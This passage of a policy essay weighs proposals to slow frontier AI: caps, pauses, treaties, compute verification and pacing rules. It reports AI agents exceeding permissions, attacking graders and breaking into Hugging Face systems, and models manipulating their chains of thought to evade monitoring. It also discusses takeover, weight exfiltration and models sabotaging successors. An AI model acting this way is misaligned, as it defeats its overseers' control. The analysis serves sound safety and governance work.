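But someone could extend Amodei's comparison with bacteria in 2028, saying that the models of 2026 were only mice and that useful research could finally begin. His argument therefore depends on today's models resembling the dangerous ones closely enough for what researchers learn now to apply later. The incidents of 2026 suggest that they do for some failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions and attacking the systems that grade them. The incidents are weaker evidence about a model that could plan patiently and conceal its aims for months.

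Automated research strengthens his case in one respect, though people often cite it as a reason not to slow down. It makes each month of delay more useful for safety. If AI made safety research four times as fast, a one-year pause in capabilities growth would allow as much safety work as four years did before. A shorter slowdown might then be enough, but only if developers used their automated researchers for safety work.

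### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki, who works at Anthropic's main competitor, reaches a similar conclusion. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Pachocki's reasons are mostly technical. One way to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. Another way is to instil good values through the text a model first learns from, but hard training on difficult goals can then teach the model to bend those values to suit the goal. Pachocki thinks improvements in alignment methods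 may not outpace those in general intelligence by enough.

Because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will behave in new situations, he thinks checking their behaviour is arguably even more important than improving the methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the models' chains of thought, which is one of the best tools for finding hidden failures, but he reports that this is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. As they become more capable, they are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers may overcome these problems, perhaps by also monitoring what happens inside the model.

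Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he favours combining a general slowdown with directing automated research towards alignment. Yet OpenAI is still helping to speed up development by building an automated AI researcher, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

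### What lead time might buy

Greenblatt (2025) gives the most detailed judgments of what extra time is worth, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The plans differ in how much political will they assume and how much time it provides. A fifth, Plan E, describes what happens when almost nobody tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
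| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | A limited share of the company's compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one expert's opinion, and nobody can test them. The plans differ in more than time, since a world capable of Plan A would presumably have better security and less racing.

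Still, Greenblatt's figures can be compared with Gan's assumptions. Reducing the risk from 75% to 7% means cutting the total hazard about 19-fold, or halving it slightly more than four times. If ten years of safety work did all of this at a steady rate, the hazard would halve about every two years and four months, while Gan assumes it halves every eight months. Greenblatt may expect the easiest discoveries to come early, or he may think safety research is harder than Gan does. By his numbers, even a very long slowdown leaves a risk that most people would find unacceptable in any other technology.

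Greenblatt can imagine a case where even AI systems that are honest, careful and good at safety research report that they can't align their successors in the time available. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubts that anyone should take such a warning at face value, because a model might just be repeating the kind of thing it was trained to say. Greenblatt shares that worry and adds that a company might respond to the warning by training the pessimism out of its models.

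Greenblatt advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, which do not need a treaty. But Plan C needs a company with a lead it can use for safety work. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch's index, and Google was only about two and a half months behind at the recent pace. If no company's unreleased models are well ahead of the others', neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could take even two months for safety work without falling behind, unless both slowed down together.

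## What would caps and pauses reach, and could they backfire?

For companies to slow down together, some rule has to bind their foreign rivals too. Two detailed proposals describe how a deal between the United States and China could do this. One would halt the growth of AI capabilities, for decades if necessary, and the other would let them grow slowly until 2040. Both rely on controlling chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that are hard to hide.

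### A halt until alignment is solved

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first deal, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The deal is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely.

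The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Its limits are powers of ten; 10^24, for example, is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

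The top limit would stop anyone from training another model with as much compute as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would then track each new chip from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is this small so that nobody could finish a banned run in any useful time on a hidden cluster below it. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need four years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would be banned. They could still finish a run of 10^22 FLOP, which inspectors should have monitored, in about two weeks.

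Governments would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Countries outside the deal would face export controls, and anyone found working towards superintelligence could face sanctions or attempts to disrupt the project. A council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto decisions made by the council's technical staff.

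### A slowdown until 2040

The second design is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt's Plan A makes similar assumptions but doesn't spell out the steps. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly and safely.

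*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes most of the steps. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, adds the temporary halt at the beginning.

1. Around 2029, the two countries agree on a deal. They declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate the details.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%. The chips go to licensed data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect.
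3. Training resumes below a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies have to publish their research.
4. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades.
5. Around 2040, if people are confident that the problem is solved, development continues towards superintelligence. If they aren't, the pause can go on.

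The slowdown in the scenario applies only to capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers." The scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

### Dangers that only a limit can reach

Safeguards, tests and hotlines all deal with a model that somebody has already trained. They fail if the model fools its testers or escapes before anyone can respond. A limit on training works even if nobody recognizes the danger, so it also covers models that nobody yet knows how to control. Scher and colleagues add that it is much easier to act before such a model exists, because afterwards governments would have to watch every computer that could run it as well as those that could train a new one.

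A binding limit also reduces what a company or country can gain by getting ahead. In Gan's model of racing, most of the pressure on each company comes from competition for the market, which audits don't remove. Under a shared limit, nobody who complies can get far ahead. Plan A reduces the gain further by making companies publish their methods, so that rivals can use a discovery almost as soon as its inventor can.

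Both designs would also help with misuse. They would delay the next generation of unguarded models, and MIRI's limits apply to developers whether or not they publish their models' parameters.

### Models that are already out

No treaty can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Existing closed models would also stay in use, prolonging whatever dangers they pose. MIRI's proposed limit on further training would stop companies from improving old models much, but training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far too little compute for inspectors to detect. Even with a cap, we would therefore still need safeguards against misuse and stronger defenses for potential targets.

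### Better algorithms under a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would take 243 times as much compute to train today. Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

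Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such discovery.

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. MIRI admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep growing through better methods. A compute cap would probably slow such research, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. But people could still test ideas on small models.

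Plan A instead lets companies look for new methods but requires them to publish what they find, and governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Publication makes it harder for official companies to hide their progress and lets outside researchers check for dangers. It also gives every good idea to anyone with hidden chips. MIRI's approach would keep those ideas from them, but only if governments could stop tens of thousands of people from sharing what they know. Neither approach looks reliable over decades.

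### Undeclared data centres

Even if inspectors found 98.5% of all chips, the rest could be enough for banned training runs. Suppose the world had ten million H100s (an invented figure) and one government had hidden 1.5% of them, or 150,000. At half their peak speed, those chips could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours, and a run a thousand times larger in about five months.

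Hidden chips matter more under a halt than under Plan A. Under a halt, the official frontier stands still, so a hidden project with enough chips would eventually pass it. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down old chips as well as new ones. Under Plan A, official projects keep advancing with far more chips than a hidden project would have. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress, which is one reason it wants the deal's work finished within a decade or two. Plan A offers less protection during its pause in the late 2030s, when the official frontier also stands still.

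### Can rivals check each other?

Without an accepted measure of capability, inspectors would have to check compute, which is easier to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a country has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training rather than running existing models.

Some of the methods are simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if countries let them into their data centres. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing without exposing companies' secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this:

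- Devices on the network cables record the data that chips exchange.
- The operator commits to these records in advance, so that it can't alter them later.
- Inspectors pick records at random and check them on machines with no outside connection, for example by repeating the calculation to see whether it gives the same result.

Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a small random sample of records. If they examined 1% of the records and a secret training run required 500 false ones, they would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. But these checks cover only data that the devices record, so a cheater would try to send information around the devices.

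Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre (interview summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one or two years to prepare. These are supporters' estimates, and nobody has run such a system between hostile states.

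The bigger obstacle may be that openness is dangerous to a country that expects a conflict. An inspector who learns where a rival's chips are also learns what to bomb or hack. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this problem is why arms-control agreements are rare. Gan's own model omits this danger and includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes.

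### Would China take the lead?

Carlsmith's worry that slowing down could help authoritarian states is, in practice, mostly a worry about China.

If the United States alone stopped advancing frontier AI, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects China to need roughly a year to close it, because Chinese developers can now copy from American ones by reading their papers, training on their models' answers, or stealing model parameters. Once American progress stopped, they would have less and less to copy and would have to rely on their own slower research. Kokotajlo concludes that slowing the United States slows China too.

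This is a good reply to the claim that any pause would immediately hand China the lead, but it depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan derives a share of 81% at the start by assuming a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up. A simpler version of his calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. If copying contributed nothing, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months. Better protection against theft would allow a longer pause. When Gan halves the rate of copying, catching up takes about 15 months instead of 12.

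So a country in the lead can pause alone for perhaps a year, but not much longer. Gan simulates what a joint pause would add, assuming that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

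In these results, the second country's cooperation hardly matters during the first year and helps mostly by letting the pause continue. But the assumption about the first finisher is strong. If each country's takeoff instead runs to its end, the probability of catastrophe after a joint two-year pause is 79%. The follower in Gan's model gains safety knowledge only half as fast and still has its whole takeoff ahead. A pause that leaves one country's safety research weak may therefore achieve little, so a treaty should probably include shared safety work.

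Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to use benefits and pressure to get nearly every other country to join.

It is less clear that China would want a deal. Plan A relies on Chinese leaders fearing that they will fall further behind. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, because China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI could be fatal. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That may be true, but Gan's work suggests that deals between equals are also harder to keep.

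### Why a fixed agreement wears out

When two countries pause together, each worries that the other will secretly start again. If the leader finds out before its rival overtakes it, it can restart too. In Gan's main example, the leader has 12 months to discover cheating that begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after a year, and 5.7 if it begins after two. The time shrinks because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, which lets a cheat advance faster, while the gap in capability between them stays the same.

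Gan then asks how much checking it takes to make cheating unattractive. He gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 1 point if both race, and 3.2 points for cheating without an answer from the other side. A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in the race. With a 32% chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

This is no better than complying. But as the time for a response shrinks, inspectors have to find more violations per month to keep the chance at 32%, and the extra work leaves both countries worse off. In month 18.9, monitoring takes 1.5 points from each country, which is everything they gain by cooperating instead of racing, so neither has a reason to stay in after that.

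| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

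The dates themselves mean little, because Gan invented the points and says that no evidence guides the most important ones. The pattern is more useful because it shows that a treaty with fixed terms gets weaker every month as chips multiply. Negotiators would therefore have to make inspections stricter over time, limit the growth of compute, or set an end date. Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement between equals possible. If monitoring cost half as much, the last deal in the table could at least begin.

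Gan treats being overtaken as decisive even when it is temporary, which strengthens the follower's incentive to cheat. In his simulation, a leader that ignores the cheating and restarts on schedule after 36 months still finishes takeoff first, so the follower would have no reason to cheat if only the finish mattered. He also assumes that governments are calculating, which makes cheating easier to deter. A reckless government might cheat anyway, and with a 32% chance of timely detection, it would succeed about two times in three.

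The pause in Plan A would last around five years, longer than any period in the table. The plan would also bring the two countries much closer in compute and methods, which shortens Gan's timeline.

### Overhang and the threat to destroy data centres

Growing compute could make a pause collapse, as Gan's clock shows, and would also make the collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues this second point, known as the overhang problem, in detail.

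Forethought, a research group, notes that Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute keep growing, because bigger models are probably a safer way to gain ability than stranger algorithms. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. The table shows how long such a burst would last if the deal broke down, assuming it would have taken a year without the deal.

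| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | How much faster | Length of the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | About a day or less |

Unused methods add to the danger. Companies publish the methods that governments have banned, so anyone who broke the ban could apply them all at once. A country that knew its rival could win in a week would be tempted to break the ban first.

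The most extreme figures are probably too high. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, which would make the burst 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. But even a burst that lasted several weeks would leave diplomats hardly any time to act.

Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on what would happen without it. Forethought points out that if an unrestrained race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race later can't make things much worse. But if the risk without the plan would have been 10% because a chip shortage prevented a sudden burst, building up chips could create a new danger.

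To address this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving messages from the other country. If either cheated, both would lose the compute they had built since the deal, leaving the world roughly where it was before.

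Forethought sees three weak points. The other side might take days to notice cheating, which could be too late. Destroying the data centres might also take days if the cheat had prepared to defend them. And leaders might decide not to attack. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because each side refrains from attacking, this scheme works only if the victim of cheating would attack and lose its own data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

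Missile launches show up on radar, but a burst of AI progress may not give such a clear signal. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this to having a panel of quarrelsome experts decide whether the missiles are in the air. A government might also trigger the destruction for other reasons, such as believing that its economy would suffer less than its rival's.

Destroying chips becomes more attractive as the fear of AI grows. The scheme therefore makes most sense for governments that are convinced the danger is extreme, and it would weaken if a later president or general secretary doubted it. In Gan's model, the threatened response to cheating is instead to resume racing, which becomes less attractive as fear grows. When Gan uses the high risks from his takeoff scenario, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race, so the threat is not credible until safety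 research has made racing less deadly.

Alternatively, Forethought suggests freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Compute would not pile up, so the world could stop again more easily. But better algorithms leak to hidden projects, and small, efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with the hardware freeze because that is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later, but they will resist destroying very profitable ones. This argument seems right, at least until someone shows that the destruction scheme would work. A hardware freeze would also slow Gan's clock.

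MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem because it keeps existing chips under guard. Its drafters accept that a country could seize its own chips and quickly break out of the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI services they already use.

### How much power would enforcement give governments?

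Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this is ordinary regulation, much like the decades-old rules for foods such as eggs or milk.

That comparison works for the chips, but less well for the requests they process. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people ask AI, at a time when most business, politics and private planning would involve AI. To protect some users, the plan would require companies to keep no records of their requests, but it would guarantee this only for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. It would allow up to 100 billion H100s' worth without that protection. It would also ban more advanced open-weight models, so people could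 not avoid monitoring by running their own.

The AI Futures Project member who replied to the essay said Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. If so, the plan should include those changes from the start. The member also argued that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because a few companies or one government might then control the strongest AI in secret. Scher and colleagues make the same argument about superintelligence, which they think would give one to ten people unprecedented power without a deal.

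These replies show that racing threatens freedom too, but the monitoring could still be abused. A government could keep the equipment and drop the privacy rules, and the other government would have little reason to object. Designs that let inspectors confirm what kind of work a chip is doing, without reading the work itself, would remove much of this danger. They deserve priority for that reason and because they protect trade secrets.

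An agreement would also need a way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have regular Cuban missile crises. The AI Futures Project replies that openness followed by hard bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a better procedure. MIRI's draft requires the council to agree on any change, so existing limits would stay in place during a dispute. But that rule could also stop the council from updating the limits as algorithms improve.

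### Would either government agree?

Neither government has shown interest in a deal of this kind. In September 2026, as leading AI executives urged caution, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Chinese state media charged that the calls to slow down came from a Cold War playbook.

The Chinese suspicion has some logic, because a limit that froze everyone in their present position would preserve the American lead. Plan A avoids this by letting China catch up, but that makes it harder to win support in Washington. According to Forethought, the plan would raise China's compute from about a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040. If the deal then failed and the new data centres were not destroyed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but one outweighed by the reduction in the risk of AI takeover.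 MIRI also lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its own proposal.

The supporters don't claim success is likely. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens.

Such deals can also break down later. Astral Codex Ten mentions the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted only a few years. This history counts more against a halt that must last several decades than against a slowdown that must last only one. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but fear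 it might not be enough.

Both proposals give governments something to do before they agree on a limit. MIRI's draft would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would not slow capability growth, and add restrictions as political support grew. Companies and governments could also develop and test the monitoring equipment now without committing to a pause. That would save a year or two if a crisis later persuaded leaders to pause. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

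## Is there a workable rule between full speed and a halt?

A government could slow its own AI companies without stopping them, and it could begin before it had a treaty. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, because competition keeps any company or country from doing so alone. The statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

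Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that, in an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft. He suspected the public would read "emerging risks" as today's agents breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant AI that could wipe out humanity. Zvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it allowed people who disagreed about the danger and when to act to sign the same letter. But the vague wording also left open what pacing would require of a company.

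### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project suggested an answer the following week in *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of Gan's main numbers. The post lists four options, roughly in order of how hard they are to carry out.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, but all their compute would have to serve customers, leaving none for training. Auditors would check that no chips were training or improving a model. A company could get around the rule by producing training data in advance and using it as soon as the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. Safety research that needs chips would stop as well. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

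The second option sets minimum shares of compute. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Auditors with access to the company's internal systems would check the shares. There are two obvious ways to cheat:

- A company could have a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.
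- A company could call capability research safety research. Much real research is a mixture of the two, so an auditor would struggle to tell them apart. Publication reduces the temptation, because the company would pay for the research and all its rivals would share the results.

Requiring researchers to publish their code could make their results less useful, though, because they may avoid experimenting on the company's best systems. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, let companies keep some details secret, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

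The third option lets companies build new models but bans them from using the newest ones for AI research. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help build their successors. The public would then get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for research, and the delay would also postpone any chance for a disobedient model to sabotage the training of the next one. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research much should find this rule easy to accept, since they would expect it to slow very little. To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Companies would try to stretch any exemption for testing or safety work, so the group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

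The last option limits risk directly. Several outside organizations, with access similar to an employee's, would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, perhaps about 1% a month. A company that made a convincing case for its safety could advance as fast as it liked. A company that caught its model trying to align a successor to the model's own goals would have a strong reason to withdraw it, and that withdrawal would reduce risk more than slowing all work equally.

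The limit is extremely loose by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The risk also accumulates each month. Three companies at 1% each would create a total risk of about 3% a month, or 42% over an 18-month takeoff. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months and the companies used their full allowance, the total would be 60%. A limit on total risk would prevent this increase.

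A risk estimate is also a matter of opinion. Companies would press assessors to lower it, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and no one could prove the bias. A fixed compute share applies to everyone, and a violation is easier to prove. Assessors would also have to start producing numerical risk estimates, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the exercise with four companies, doesn't contain.

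### How much each rule slows things down

Gan's model, in which research speed scales with the square root of research compute, gives a rough idea of the delays. Cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would slow it to about a third of its original speed. The table applies Gan's equations to the AI Futures Project's settings. The project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the table shows the minimum shares with and without this spillover.

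| Rule, starting at the Automated Coder | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23 months |
| AI research uses models at least nine months old | About 26 months |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25%, with spillover | About 28 months |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25%, without spillover | About 33 months |
| Risk limit of 1.6% a month per company | Up to 30 months, or 43 if safety research is half as productive |

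The 12-month pause delays the end by only about five months, because chips keep accumulating while it lasts. The risk limit is Gan's, which is a little looser than the group's.

When the delay happens also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. Minimum shares instead add most of their delay at lower levels of capability. The rule on older models adds more of its delay near the end.

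Gan's results still favour minimum shares. He tried ten versions of how safety research might work, setting each rule to cause a year's delay in total. Minimum shares reduced the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The results for the risk limit ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, and those for older models from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. When safety research is weak, late delays can raise the risk, as late pauses can. Minimum shares may therefore be the safer choice for a government that doesn't know how well safety research works, even if a well-run risk limit would be better.

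### Finding out where the chips go

By November, the AI Futures Project had concentrated on verifying how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report this use and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off depends on verified reports, including rules that aren't about compute. For example, a company barred from using its newest model for research could secretly run it on chips that nobody is checking.

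Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how the reports would work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, type of work, model and data. The records would go into a public summary. In their example, a company spends about two thirds of its compute on capability research and a fifth on serving customers. Under a pacing rule, capability research would fall to about a fifth and serving customers would rise to half.

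They concede that basic auditing could not enforce a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would go about 18% faster than the government intended, which would make the cap less effective but not useless.

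In a shorter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress, by a year. Gan's equations give about seven months for the same cap, though they cover only the period from the Automated Coder onwards and start from a lower share of research. Larsen and Dean expect even a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the delay to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

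Disclosure alone does not affect capability growth, since a company could report that it spends two thirds of its compute on capability research and carry on. It would still be useful before any cap exists, because companies could see whether their rivals were holding back, which is a condition for lasting pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Governments could also learn how well the auditing works before much depends on it.

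### Waiting for a danger threshold

IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, making its models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

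The threshold is appealing because people don't have to agree on a forecast to accept it. Someone who expects automated research to change little can accept it because they think companies will never reach it, while someone who expects an explosion gets a way to slow it. IFP also wants any early measures to impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

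But IFP leaves the thresholds for later work, and the rule's effectiveness depends on them. If the government sets them too high, most of the acceleration may already have happened when the rule takes effect, as Cunningham and colleagues' model suggests. The AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees that a company has passed a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones too. An early threshold with weak consequences would be a better start than a late one with strong consequences.

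Some people don't want to wait for any threshold. In August, members of the AI Futures Project all wanted to try moderate slowdowns straight away, but disagreed about whether aggressive ones would do much good. By November, Lifland was writing that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks it is probably right to slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and governance to brake later. Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing agency, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

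### Can a rule limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its companies has to keep the monthly danger below some limit without delaying them so long that another country takes the lead. Gan tests when a rule can guarantee limits on both danger and delay. In his scenario, the danger limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% altogether, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

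Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days. This is 57 times the limit, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, and at the rate of learning Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last no more than 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. The lowest productivity that could possibly be enough is therefore:

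17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. The real minimum is higher, because at 0.57 no compute is left for building the new models.

Gan then describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. For the first 12 months, companies devote all their compute to safety. Their stock of chips quadruples in that time, so they can then follow the full-speed development path one year late, using an eighth of their compute instead of half, and devote the rest to safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any rule would work.

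Customers would get nothing until month 30, losing all of AI's value in the first two years and 13% of it over five. If the government were sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan would be enough. Companies would learn for 7.5 months and then serve customers while they developed new models. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value under this plan, which would also leave a risk of about 8%.

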